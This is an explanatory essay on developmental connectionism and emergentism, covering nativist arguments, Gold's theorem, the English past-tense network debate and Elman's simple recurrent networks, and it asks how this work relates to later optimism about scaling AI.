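# Developmental connectionism and emergentism as forerunners of optimism about scaling AI

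## Background on nativism, connectionism and the scaling hypothesis

Developmental connectionism is an approach to child psychology that models the growth of knowledge with artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. In the 1990s a group of psychologists, linguists and modellers used such networks to argue that much of human knowledge, including grammar, emerges from general learning mechanisms applied to structured experience. From the late 2010s engineers trained far larger networks on far more text, and some people came to expect that the same basic method would produce general intelligence. The two ideas look similar, but it is harder to establish whether the older one led to the newer one or supports it.

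The psychologists were arguing about how a child comes to know, for example, that "the boys who chase the dog" takes the verb "run" and not "runs". The verb has to agree with "boys", five words earlier, even though the nearest noun, "dog", is singular. Short sentences such as "the boys run" and "the dog runs" don't teach this, because they also fit a rule on which the verb agrees with the nearest noun. Yet English speakers reliably end up with the correct rule.

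Nativists hold that important knowledge, or learning machinery dedicated to one domain, is inborn. Empiricists hold that knowledge comes mainly from experience, through learning mechanisms that serve many domains. According to Dupre's *Innateness and Language*, everyone accepts that something about human beings lets them learn languages when other species cannot, and the modern disagreement is over whether that something is dedicated to language.

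### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known nativist answer comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. He and the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought of language as the manipulation of symbols according to clear rules. This was the mainstream view in the 1970s, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), a short history based on the recollections of the psychologist James McClelland. If grammar is a system of rules, a child has to find the right ones. Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that the speech children hear contains too little information to identify them.

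Dupre sets out the argument in steps. Children acquire some piece of grammar. They hear certain utterances and have general-purpose ways of learning, including statistical inference. If those ways of learning could not get them from the utterances to the grammar, something inborn must make up the difference. This is not enough to establish nativism about language, which also requires the inborn contribution to be specific to language. Fodor took that contribution to be actual knowledge of which languages are possible, while most nativists now think of it as a limit on how a language system can develop.

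Chomsky's standard example is how English speakers turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" A child might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front. Applied to "The man who is tall is in the room", that rule gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", a mistake that, according to Chomsky, children do not make. The correct rule is to move the main verb, identified by its place in the sentence's structure, wherever it falls in the string of words. Chomsky thought that the first rule was simpler and that a person might go through much of life without hearing a sentence that refutes it. Agreement across a relative clause, as in the sentence about the boys and the dog, poses the same kind of problem.

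The weak point is the claim about what children hear, which Chomsky asserted more than he documented. In 2002 Pullum and Scholz searched records of speech to children and found utterances such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", in which the main verb has moved past the embedded one. Legate and Yang replied that sentences of the relevant kind make up only about 0.05% of the corpus. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after about 4,280,000 sentences. At Legate and Yang's rate, some 2,000 of these would be of the relevant kind. That is not obviously too few, although a child who masters questions early will have heard fewer. Legate and Yang's stronger point is that a learner that generalises from such rare sentences might also generalise from slips of the tongue.

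Lasnik and Lidz object instead that hearing the main verb move does not show a child that the other verb can't. The same difficulty comes up throughout grammar. English speakers don't turn "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell his car and?", though it is hard to see which sentence in a child's experience could show that the question is wrong. Children hear grammatical sentences but get little or no systematic information about which sentences are ungrammatical. Linguists call this missing information negative evidence, and a 1967 theorem seemed to prove that learners need it.

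### What Gold proved

E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of sentences and a learner as any procedure that guesses the language from the sentences it has received so far. The learner receives only grammatical sentences, in any order, with repeats allowed, and every sentence of the language appears at least once. It succeeds if, however long it takes, it reaches a correct guess and never changes that guess. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner can succeed on every language in it, whatever the order of the sentences.

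In one simple class of languages, the first allows only "very old", the second also allows "very very old", and each later language adds a sentence with one more "very". The class also includes a language that allows any number of "verys". A hostile teacher offers sentences from the first language until the learner settles on it, then adds the new sentence from the second until the learner settles on that, and so on. If the learner keeps moving to the next language forever, it hears every sentence of the unlimited language without ever settling on it. If it settles on the unlimited language at some point, the teacher stops adding sentences and repeats the earlier ones, so the learner stays wrong. If it never moves on from one of the limited languages, it fails to learn the next. Every learner therefore fails on some language in the class, and the same is true of any class that contains an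 endless sequence of ever larger languages and a language that combines them all.

Nativists used Gold's result to argue that since children do learn their languages, they can't be choosing among all conceivable languages, and that whatever narrows the choice is presumably inborn. Textbook treatments such as LibreTexts' *Underdetermination and Innateness* call the conflict between Gold's result and children's success "Gold's paradox", and present a largely innate cognitive architecture as one way to resolve it.

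Johnson argues that the inference confuses two meanings of "learnable". Gold's learner has unlimited time but must identify the language exactly, even from the hostile teacher. A child has about five years, only needs to end up speaking something close enough to the local language, and learns from people who are not trying to mislead. If Gold's criterion included a deadline, no learner could meet it even for two overlapping languages, because the teacher could fill the available time with sentences that belong to both. Johnson observes that Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits what any calculator can compute, without making working calculators less useful.

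Johnson's paper is almost as critical of the empiricists. In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), the central book of the emergentist programme, Elman, Bates and four colleagues wrote that relative clauses have the sort of structure that may make a language unlearnable according to Gold. But Gold's result is about classes of languages, and any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children, like some connectionist networks, predict what they will hear and treat failed predictions as negative evidence. This may well help real children, but it doesn't answer Gold, because his theorem already covers learners of this kind.

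So the theorem settles nothing about children either way. Chater and Vitányi's *'Ideal learning' of natural language* later countered the pessimism it had encouraged with positive results about learning from exposure alone. The remaining nativist case is an empirical argument about what children hear and what a general learner can extract from it. Connectionists had something new to offer on the second question.

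### Networks that learn from error

A connectionist network consists of units, each with a level of activity, and connections of varying strength between them. These strengths are the network's weights. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and turns the total into an activity of its own, commonly through an S-shaped curve that keeps the value between 0 and 1. What the network knows lies in its weights, and to learn is to change them. The simplest method that uses errors is the delta rule, which Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, give in this form:

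change in weight = learning rate × (target − actual activity) × activity of the sending unit

Suppose an output unit stands for "run" and, for simplicity, its activity equals its total input. The input unit for "boys" is on, with activity 1, and its connection to "run" has a weight of 0.2. The unit for "boy" is off, with activity 0. The activity of "run" is therefore 0.2 when it should be 1, an error of 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from "boys" rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08, to 0.28. The weight from "boy" doesn't change, because the rule multiplies by the input unit's activity, which is 0. The next time, the error is 0.72 and the weight rises by 0.072. The steps keep shrinking as the error does.

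Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that a network with only inputs and outputs can learn just a limited range of tasks this way. For example, it cannot learn to tell whether the pattern on a row of six on-off units is the same read from either end, because it adds up evidence from each unit separately and no single unit carries any evidence about symmetry. The network needs hidden units, which sit between input and output and can respond to combinations of inputs. But nobody can say in advance what a hidden unit's activity should be, so the delta rule has no target for it.

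Backpropagation supplies the missing error signal by working backwards from the outputs. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 0.5 to the output unit for "run", whose activity is too low by 0.8, and a weight of −0.4 to the one for "runs", whose activity is too high by 0.3. The hidden unit's share of the error is 0.5 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × (−0.3) = 0.52. This is positive, so more activity in the hidden unit would have reduced the error, and the procedure adjusts the weights leading into it to make it more active. (With S-shaped units, the slope of the curve scales each term.) The same step repeats for any earlier layer. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used the method to train a network with two hidden units to solve the symmetry problem, which took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns.

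Their other demonstration matters more for psychology. They gave a network facts about two families, one English and one Italian, whose trees had the same shape. One such fact was who Colin's aunt was. Each person had a separate input unit, and nothing in the input marked anyone's nationality, age or parentage. The network trained on 100 of the 104 facts and then got the other four right. When Rumelhart and colleagues inspected the six hidden units that received the names, they found that one distinguished English from Italian, another tracked generation and another tracked the branch of the family. The network represented Colin as a pattern of activity across several units, each of which also helped represent other people. This distributed representation explains why the network got the unseen facts right, because what it learned about one person carried over to others with similar patterns.

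### San Diego

Several researchers discovered backpropagation independently, but the Parallel Distributed Processing group around David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton got psychologists interested in it. The group published two volumes under that name in 1986. McClelland had a background in animal learning and sensory physiology, and could not reconcile Chomsky's and Fodor's abstractions with the graded, context-sensitive responses he knew from recordings of single neurons. He and Rumelhart had built a model of letter recognition in which one unit stood for one letter or word. Stanford HAI reports that Hinton proposed spreading each symbol across many units instead.

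Rumelhart worked at the Institute for Cognitive Science of the University of California, San Diego, and much of the developmental work of the 1990s developed around that campus. Michael Jordan issued a report there in 1986 on networks that handle sequences. Jeffrey Elman, a San Diego linguist who had modelled speech perception with McClelland, then built a network that took its own previous state as input and learned to predict the next word. The entry on recurrent networks in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this work from Jordan through Elman to *Rethinking Innateness*. The 1986 volumes also contained a model of the English past tense, which started a long dispute about whether networks can replace rules.

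### Emergentism and the blank slate

Empiricists would welcome a network that starts with random weights and learns grammar. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out that the link between connectionism and the rejection of nativism is not clear-cut, and that nativists can also use connectionist models. The 1990s group called its own position emergentism, the view that complex knowledge arises from the interaction of simple mechanisms, bodily constraints and input, without being specified in advance.

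An emergentist can accept a great deal of inborn structure so long as none of it amounts to a grammar, though people sometimes confuse this position with the old doctrine that the mind starts as a blank slate. The symmetry network had a hidden layer from the start, and without one it would have failed whatever its experience. Its designers also chose the learning rule and the range of the starting weights. Choices like these give a learner its inductive bias, which every learner has and which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Dupre makes a similar point about Michael Tomasello, a leading opponent of inborn grammar, who credits children with inborn capacities for attention, pattern recognition, collaboration and reading other people's minds.

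"Emergence" has since acquired another meaning in machine learning. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, contrast the two meanings. McClelland and like-minded psychologists start from an ability people are known to have and explain how it could arise from parts that lack it. Machine-learning researchers tend to use the word for unpredicted abilities that appear abruptly as a model grows.

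### Scaling, timelines and three separate questions

For years backpropagation networks performed poorly on problems of realistic size. Better training techniques, large data sets and more computing power changed that. Thomas and McClelland estimate that computing power has risen perhaps a million-fold since the early 1990s. Researchers then noticed that a network's error on fresh data falls as a power law of the computing power used to train it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 for different tasks, which means that ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 15% to 55%.

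The scaling hypothesis goes much further than this finding about prediction error. It is the claim that enlarging general-purpose networks, their data and their computing power is enough, or nearly enough, for general intelligence. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern credits an early form of it to "a few pioneers in connectionism". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the ambitious version, according to which new abilities keep emerging, cannot be tested until its supporters say which abilities will appear and when.

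A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of general ability. Someone can accept the scaling hypothesis and still think the necessary scale is a century away. Scaling optimism, the expectation that scaling will produce general competence, comes in degrees and often accompanies a short timeline.

Three questions about the emergentists are easy to confuse, but an answer to one settles little about the others: whether they were right about children, whether their ideas reached the people who later put their faith in large networks and changed what those people believed, and whether their premises, if true, give anyone a reason to expect general AI soon. Deep learning uses backpropagation, although Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the method in its original form was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", and McClelland, by his own account, was "never thinking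 about building an AI". A correct theory of how children learn would not tell us when to expect general AI either. If a child does get grammar from a few million sentences by general mechanisms, then a human brain can learn that way, but we still would not know how large a machine would have to be to do the same, or when anyone will build one that can do everything else.

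## Simulations of the English past tense

Many English-speaking children first use a few common past tenses correctly, such as "went", then start adding "-ed" to verbs that don't take it, as in "goed", and eventually return to the correct forms. Psychologists call this U-shaped learning because a graph of accuracy against age dips and then recovers.

Children in the middle stage also add "-ed" to verbs they have never heard in the past tense. Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children taught the invented verb "rick" tend to say that somebody "ricked". They can't have memorised "ricked" or "goed" from adults. The natural explanation is that children first memorise words one by one, then discover a rule and apply it too widely, and finally learn which verbs are exempt.

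The stages are less tidy than this suggests. The same child may say "ate", "eated" and "ated" in one conversation, and the errors take years to disappear completely. They are also a minority throughout, and most children add "-ed" to irregular verbs less than 10% of the time.

### The 1986 network

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a network that went through the same stages as children but contained no rule. If a network could do this, the stages would no longer be evidence for a rule. The paper borrowed an analogy from Elizabeth Bates, who later co-wrote *Rethinking Innateness*. The cells of a honeycomb form a regular pattern because balls of wax press against each other. A rule can describe this pattern, but nothing in the process that forms it contains the rule.

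The network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Every input unit connected to every output unit, making 211,600 connections, with no hidden units between them. After each verb, a simple version of the delta rule adjusted the weights leading to any output unit that was wrong.

Turning words into patterns of active units was the hard part, because the order of the sounds matters. Rumelhart and McClelland started from triples, each made up of a sound and its two neighbours. "Came" contains three: k between the start of the word and the vowel, the vowel between k and m, and m between the vowel and the end of the word. With 35 different sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, even without counting word boundaries, and a network with a unit for each would need about two billion connections. So they described the triples by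 broader features. One unit, for example, responded to any vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air through the mouth, as k and m do. They also switched on most of the units for similar features, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to verbs that sounded like it.

The simulation used 506 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten rounds on the ten most common verbs, eight of which were irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 rounds. They kept the remaining 86 for testing.

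After the first ten rounds the network did well on all ten verbs. When the new verbs were added, its performance fell on the common irregular verbs but not on the common regular ones. For about 20 rounds it favoured forms like "gived" over "gave". The correct forms then slowly recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. In this part of the work, the researchers measured how well the network's output matched a short list of candidates, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", because they estimated that having it produce words freely throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time.

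A smaller network in the same chapter shows how the dip arises. It has eight input and eight output units, and each pattern switches on three inputs: one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8. This gives 18 patterns, but one, 1-4-7, is an exception and stays unchanged. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, after which it got each output unit right about 90% of the time. The exception made no difference at this stage because the network had only two patterns to learn.

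They then trained the network on all 18 patterns. Seventeen of these pushed the weights towards swapping, and after ten rounds the network swapped the exception as well. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. But the learning rule changes weights only after errors, so as errors on the regular patterns became rare, the exception accounted for more of the changes. After 500 rounds the network got nearly everything right.

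The full network also matched finer details of children's behavior. Preschool children tend to leave verbs ending in t or d unchanged, as if they were all like "hit", and the network developed the same tendency. Children add "-ed" most often to verbs like "blow" and least often to verbs like "feel" and "catch". The network's ranking was similar, especially early in the second phase. Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation is that "felt" and "caught" end in t, as many regular past tenses do, whereas "blew" has little in common with the general pattern. The network mostly added "-ed" to new irregular verbs, but it also produced "wept" and "clung".

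They concluded that a learner of the past tense has no rule to discover: "The child need not figure out what the rules are".

### Pinker and Prince's objections

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long reply, *On Language and Connectionism*. They pointed out that the dip began exactly when the researchers changed the training vocabulary, raising the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80% between one round and the next. They argued that with a different training schedule, the same network could produce almost any curve, including one that started with "-ed" errors and then improved.

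Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change. They defended it by arguing that children can learn past tenses only for verbs they already know well in the present, and that vocabulary grows explosively at some point. The verbs added during that growth would be less common, and so mostly regular.

Pinker and Prince checked this against Roger Brown's records of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. At every stage, about half of the verbs each child used were regular. That share didn't consistently rise before the first errors, and a burst of vocabulary didn't always precede them. In the adult speech that Eve heard, irregular verbs occurred three times as often as regular ones. The network, by contrast, was trained on "go" and "went" only ten times before many regular verbs were added. Nouns are even harder for the 1986 explanation, because regular plurals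 are in the majority from the start, yet Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

This is a strong objection to the 1986 account of why the errors begin, but it doesn't establish what does start them. Pinker and Prince thought the most likely explanation was that a child must first work out that "went" is the past tense of "go". Until then, the child has no pairs of forms to extract a pattern from. The network's training didn't require this step, because the researchers supplied every stem together with its past tense.

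Pinker and Prince also thought the finished network was not very good. Of the 72 new regular verbs in the test, six, including "jump" and "soak", produced no clear answer. Another 18 produced at least one clear wrong answer, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". They counted all 24 as failures, or 33%. Rumelhart and McClelland had been more generous, since the correct form was also among the clear answers for 12 of the 18 verbs with wrong answers. Adults do much better on either count. Someone who knows the rule can add "-ed" to any stem, whatever it sounds like, but the network had no general representation of a stem and had learned only what to do with particular sounds.

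Some of the trouble came from coding words as triples of sounds. "Slit" and "silt" share no triples, so at that level they are no more alike than two unrelated words. In the Australian language Oykangand, "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight) contain exactly the same triples, so the scheme can't tell them apart. These are faults of one way of coding sounds, and a better code could fix them without adding rules.

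Another of Pinker and Prince's arguments also applies to better networks. They sketched a learner that uses rules and still shows U-shaped learning. It stores every change it notices as a possible rule, and scores each rule by the number of verbs that have followed it, multiplied by how closely the new verb resembles them. Suppose it has met "spoke" and two regular verbs. For "speak", the irregular change might score 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and the regular one 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the learner says "spoke". After two more regular verbs, the regular change scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the learner says "speaked". The U therefore comes from competition between patterns that get stronger with use, which can happen in both rule-based learners and networks. If so, we can't use U-shaped learning to determine which kind of learner a child is.

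In a letter the same year, Pinker and Prince denied having claimed that such networks could not in principle learn the past tense. They were asking how people do it. In another exchange, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that connectionists had to choose between proposing a specific network, whose predictions could turn out wrong, and appealing to a class of networks flexible enough to learn anything, which would explain nothing until someone said which rules it implemented.

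### A vocabulary that grows gradually

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman tried to produce U-shaped learning without the jump in vocabulary, using networks with hidden units trained by backpropagation. Their 1991 paper, *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron*, describes a network trained on four kinds of change modelled on English: adding a suffix, changing a vowel, leaving the stem alone, and replacing it with something unrelated, as in "go" and "went". According to Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell, this network showed U-shaped learning but never completely mastered the task.

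Plunkett and Marchman gave the more direct reply in 1993, in *From rote learning to system building*. They started with a small vocabulary and added verbs gradually, testing the network on old and new verbs as they went. At first the network behaved as if it had memorised each verb separately. As the vocabulary grew, it began to extend the regular pattern to new verbs and to make errors on some irregular ones. Plunkett (1996), in *Development in a Connectionist Framework*, compares the network's errors with those of one of 83 children whose speech Marcus and colleagues had analysed. The child and the network both began with an error-free period and made few errors overall.

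This answers the charge that only a sudden change in the input could produce the dip, but not every objection in the 1988 paper. The shift still depended on how many regular and irregular verbs the network had been trained on, so the explanation works only if children's vocabularies contain a suitable mixture of the two. The network also still received stems already paired with their past tenses.

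Plunkett conceded that the 1986 model had "a lot of fundamental design problems" and that later work had fixed only some of them. He thought its lasting lesson was to be careful about inferring mechanisms from behaviour. In 1993, Marchman damaged a trained network that used the same connections for regular and irregular verbs, and it got worse at the regular verbs but kept the irregular ones. Some people with language disorders also keep irregular verbs and lose regular ones, while others show the reverse, but Marchman's result makes this weaker evidence for two separate systems than it seems.

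### Later verdicts and modern networks

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was "not clear who 'won' the debate", but they thought the core ideas of the 1986 model had spread through the study of language and drawn attention to language's statistical structure.

Modern networks then removed much of the doubt about accuracy. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) used a network that reads a stem sound by sound and writes out the past tense the same way, so it doesn't need triples. It learned its training verbs almost perfectly and was very accurate on new regular ones. Corkery and colleagues (2019) tested whether such networks treat invented verbs as people do. The networks matched human judgements poorly, and those that differed only in their random starting weights gave noticeably different answers. So a single network can learn the English past tense well without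 necessarily learning it the way people do. Pinker and Prince said they had been asking all along whether networks learn it as people do.

### Abrupt change from gradual learning

The emergentists drew a broader lesson from this work, which Plunkett put as "new behaviour need not mean new mechanisms". A network's behaviour can change suddenly while its weights change only a little at a time, so when a child suddenly does something new, it may not be because a new part of the mind has switched on.

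The past tense is not the best example of sudden change without a sudden cause. The sudden drop in the 1986 model had a sudden cause, and children's progress isn't especially sudden. McClelland and Patterson even count children's gradual acquisition of the regular past tense in favour of networks, on the grounds that acquiring a rule ought to be abrupt.

In 1992, Plunkett and three colleagues built a network to connect pictures with their names. It learned to reproduce both, and the researchers tested whether it could supply one when given only the other. For a long time it named few pictures correctly. Then, as Plunkett describes it, correct naming rose steeply without apparent warning, much as many children's vocabularies do towards the end of their second year. Some psychologists had explained the children's spurt as a sudden insight that things have names. The network's spurt happened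 with no change in its design or training material. The network also went through an earlier spurt in understanding names, and researchers later found a spurt in children's comprehension too.

Simple arithmetic shows one way this can happen. The chance that a unit gives the right answer often follows an S-shaped curve as its input grows. Suppose that training raises the input in equal steps, and that the chance goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. If a name comes out correctly only when ten such units are all right, and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct name goes from 0.1% to 4%, 28%, 62% and 83%. The individual units improve by less and less, while the score for whole names suddenly takes off. (The same point has come up in arguments over sudden gains in large language models.)

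*Rethinking Innateness* extends the idea to biology, where small changes in the timing of development can dramatically affect an individual or a species. In *Rethinking learning*, the psychologist Virginia Valian (1999) called the book's mathematical models of change stipulative and argued that models of this kind cannot refer to mental representations at all. An equation whose curve has the right shape is fairly easy to find, and it doesn't by itself explain what is changing in the child.

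That complaint applies less to the naming network, because it has to learn something to produce its curve. But it learned from pictures paired with their names, while a child often hears a word when its referent is absent or unclear. Plunkett also acknowledged that networks like this learn slowly, whereas a child may need to hear a new word only once. The simulation shows that a spurt alone does not prove that a new mechanism is at work. One could still cause the spurt in children, and finding out would take evidence about what happens inside the child before and during it.

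Gradual learning also does not always produce sudden changes. The 1986 network used the same learning rule throughout, but it switched to "gived" suddenly and then took most of the remaining training rounds to return to "gave".

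## Elman's simple recurrent networks

The 1986 past-tense network received a whole verb at once, so it needed its awkward triples to record the order of the sounds. Sentences are even harder to represent this way. A network could have one set of input units for the first word, another for the second and so on, but its designer would have to decide in advance how long a sentence can be, and what the network learned about a word in one position wouldn't carry over to the next. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gives the example of 011100000 and 000111000. The second is the first shifted by two places, but in a network with one unit per place, the two patterns share only one active unit.

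Elman's solution was to present one item at a time and give the network a memory. Michael Jordan's 1986 design had fed a network's previous output back to it as an extra input. Elman fed back the activity of the hidden units instead. Hidden units have no target values to match, so they can store whatever information about the past helps with the task.

### How the network works

A simple recurrent network has input, hidden and output units, plus one context unit for every hidden unit. At each step the context units hold a copy of the hidden units' activity from the step before. (At the very first step, Elman set them all to 0.5.) The current word and the context together determine the new hidden state, which in turn determines the output:

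hidden(t) = f(W × input(t) + U × hidden(t − 1) + b)

output(t) = f(V × hidden(t) + c)

Here t is the step number and f is the usual S-shaped curve. W, U and V are the weights on the connections from the input, context and hidden units, and b and c are constants that raise or lower each unit's total. After each step, the network copies its new hidden state into the context units over connections that training doesn't change.

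A single made-up hidden unit shows how this produces a memory. Suppose it has a weight of 3 from "boys", −3 from "boy" and 0 from every other word, a weight of 6 from its own copy, and a constant of −3. If the first word is "boys", its input is 3 + 6 × 0.5 − 3 = 3, which the curve turns into an activity of 0.95. During the next words, "who Mary chases", the unit receives only its own copy and the constant, and its activity goes to 0.94, 0.93 and 0.93. If the first word had been "boy", the activity would have started at 0.05 and risen to 0.07. So the unit still separates plural from singular three words later, when the network must predict "feed" or "feeds". A trained network typically spreads such information over many units.

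Elman trained his networks to predict the next item. At each step he compared the output with the item that came next and used backpropagation to adjust the weights. He did not trace the error back through earlier steps, so the training treats the context as ordinary input. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) call this procedure "completely local in time" and report that it could still teach a network to recognise the strings of a small artificial grammar perfectly. The drawback is that training does not directly reinforce storing a word that the network will need five words later. Some trace of the word has to survive by chance before training can strengthen it.

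### Prediction as a learning signal

Learning to predict the next word requires no separate teacher, because the word that follows supplies the correct answer. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) gives further reasons for training networks on prediction. Listeners predict what they are about to hear, and unexpected words produce a distinctive electrical response in the brain. Like the philosopher Jesse Prinz, Elman also thought that failed predictions could substitute for negative evidence.

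This doesn't get round Gold's theorem, which allows for a hostile teacher. But Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, point out that the theorem doesn't apply if sentences occur at random with stable probabilities. Under that assumption, a kind of sentence that should have appeared many times by now but hasn't is probably ungrammatical. A network that learns to predict how likely each word is can use this evidence without anyone correcting it.

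### Finding words and word classes

In one early test, Elman trained a network to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s arranged in groups of three. The first two digits in each group were random, and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. After 600 passes through 3,000 digits, the network's error dropped at every third digit, the only reliably predictable one in each group.

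Another sequence had consonants in random order, but one "a" always followed "b", two "i"s followed "d" and three "u"s followed "g". The network learned to predict the vowels and when the next consonant was due, though not which consonant it would be. A network without context units couldn't have done this, because on receiving a "u" it would have no record of how many had come before.

If error falls where a sequence is predictable, it might also show where words begin and end. Elman wrote a program that produced 200 sentences from a vocabulary of 15 words, and joined them without spaces into a stream of 4,963 letters. Each letter had an arbitrary five-digit code. A network with 20 hidden units went through the stream ten times, predicting the next letter. Its error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, because the earlier letters left fewer possibilities for the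 next one.

These boundaries were a matter of degree. For instance, the "y" in "they" was ambiguous, and two words that often occur together could look like one. Elman compared this to the way young children treat stock phrases as single words, but warned that the simulation should not "be taken as a model of word acquisition". Prediction is not a child's main goal in learning language, and children can also use the situation and the meaning of what they hear. The simulation shows only that the letters contain information about word boundaries and that a network of this kind can extract it. Experiments would be needed to find out whether infants use similar information.

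Elman's best-known simulation used whole words. He put 29 nouns and verbs into classes such as humans, foods, breakable objects and verbs of eating, and generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from templates such as "human, verb of eating, food". Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input made "cat" more similar to "mouse" than to "eat". He trained a network with 150 hidden units on six passes through the sentences.

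No learner could predict the exact next word, because several foods can follow "woman eat". The best it can do is activate each possible word in proportion to its probability. The network's error against the words that actually came next was therefore 0.88, close to the 1.0 that a network would have scored by leaving every output unit off. So Elman counted how often each word followed each sentence beginning in the training set, and compared the network's outputs with these likelihoods.

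One of his measures was the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. For example, if two words are equally likely and the network gives them activities of 0.4 and 0.3, the cosine is 0.99. The network's average was 0.916. He tested the network on sentences it had trained on, so this score shows that it had learned their statistics but not that it could handle new sentences.

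The network's hidden states reflected categories of words that nobody had given it. Elman froze the weights, ran the sentences through once more and recorded the hidden state after every word. He then averaged the states for each of the 29 words and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs. The verbs divided by whether they needed an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate. Among the animates, humans separated from animals and large animals from small ones, while the inanimates included groups of breakable and edible things.

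In a footnote to the same paper, Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out that averaging over contexts can make "cat" and "mouse" look alike even in a network that has learned nothing. This is because a hidden state depends partly on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words. Elman responded by grouping all of the roughly 27,000 individual states. He reports that this gave the same tree, with no occurrence of one word on another word's branch. Running the analysis on an untrained network would be a better check. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), Elman reports something close to this for a network that learned a more complex grammar. Its hidden states had "no discernible structure" before training.

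In another test of the 1990 network, Elman replaced "man" with "zog", a word absent from its training, and allowed no further learning. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Since the network had learned nothing about "zog", its position must have come from the surrounding words. A learner could plausibly guess what sort of word a new one is this way, but not what it refers to. James McClelland joked that the network's task was like trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

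### Agreement across relative clauses

Sentences of two or three words don't contain the kind of structure linguists had in mind when they said language can't be learned from statistics. In 1963 George Miller and Noam Chomsky gave an example in which the verb "are" agrees with "people" 17 words earlier. A learner that only counted which words occur together would have to hear "people" and "are" with every possible sequence of words between them, and there are far more such sequences than seconds in a lifetime.

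Elman replied that this argument applies to a learner whose knowledge is a table of counts. A network uses statistics to adjust its weights, but the resulting function also gives answers for sequences it was not trained on, and only a test can show whether those answers are right.

He had run such a test in 1991. The artificial language had ten nouns, twelve verbs, the word "who" and a full stop. Verbs agreed with their subjects, and some required an object, some allowed one and some ruled it out. Relative clauses could contain further relative clauses. The network had 70 hidden units and trained on four sets of 10,000 sentences, with five passes through each. The first set had no relative clauses. In the next three, 25%, 50% and then 75% of the sentences had them.

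On new sentences, the average cosine between the network's output and the likelihoods was 0.852. Elman uses "boys who Mary chases feed cats" to illustrate what the network had learned. After "chases" it predicted a plural verb, even though the nearest noun was the singular "Mary". It also didn't predict another noun there. "Chases" always requires an object, but "boys" has already filled that role.

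To find out how the network did this, Elman looked for the directions in which its hidden state varied most. One of them tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. He compared two new sentences, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The network's states differed along this direction throughout the identical relative clause and converged at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered. This is good evidence that the network did more than match nearby words.

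The network performed less well on sentences with more embedded clauses, and its representation of the clauses degraded after about three levels of embedding. People also struggle with sentences like "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away". Linguists usually attribute this to limited memory and hold that the grammar itself has no such limit. Elman's network has no separate grammar and memory, so its performance declines gradually as sentences get more complicated. Elman considered this an advantage, because people's limits also depend on what the sentence is about. He thought "the planet the astronomer the university hired saw exploded" was easier to understand than the cat sentence, despite having the same structure.

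### Whether training has to start small

Elman originally gave the network the full mixture of sentences from the beginning, and he introduced the gradual increase in complexity only after it failed even on the training data. The network sometimes got the distant agreement between "boys" and "see" right but produced "girl chase" inside the relative clause. He got the same result with several starting points, architectures and learning settings.

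The 1993 paper used this failure to develop a theory about childhood. The staged training was unrealistic, because parents don't hold back relative clauses until a child has mastered simple sentences. But children's memories do improve as they grow. Elman therefore gave a new network the full language from the start and limited its memory instead, by resetting the context units after every third or fourth word. After 12 passes he lengthened the interval to four or five words, and two stages later to six or seven, before he stopped resetting the units. The network eventually performed as well as the one that had started with simple sentences.

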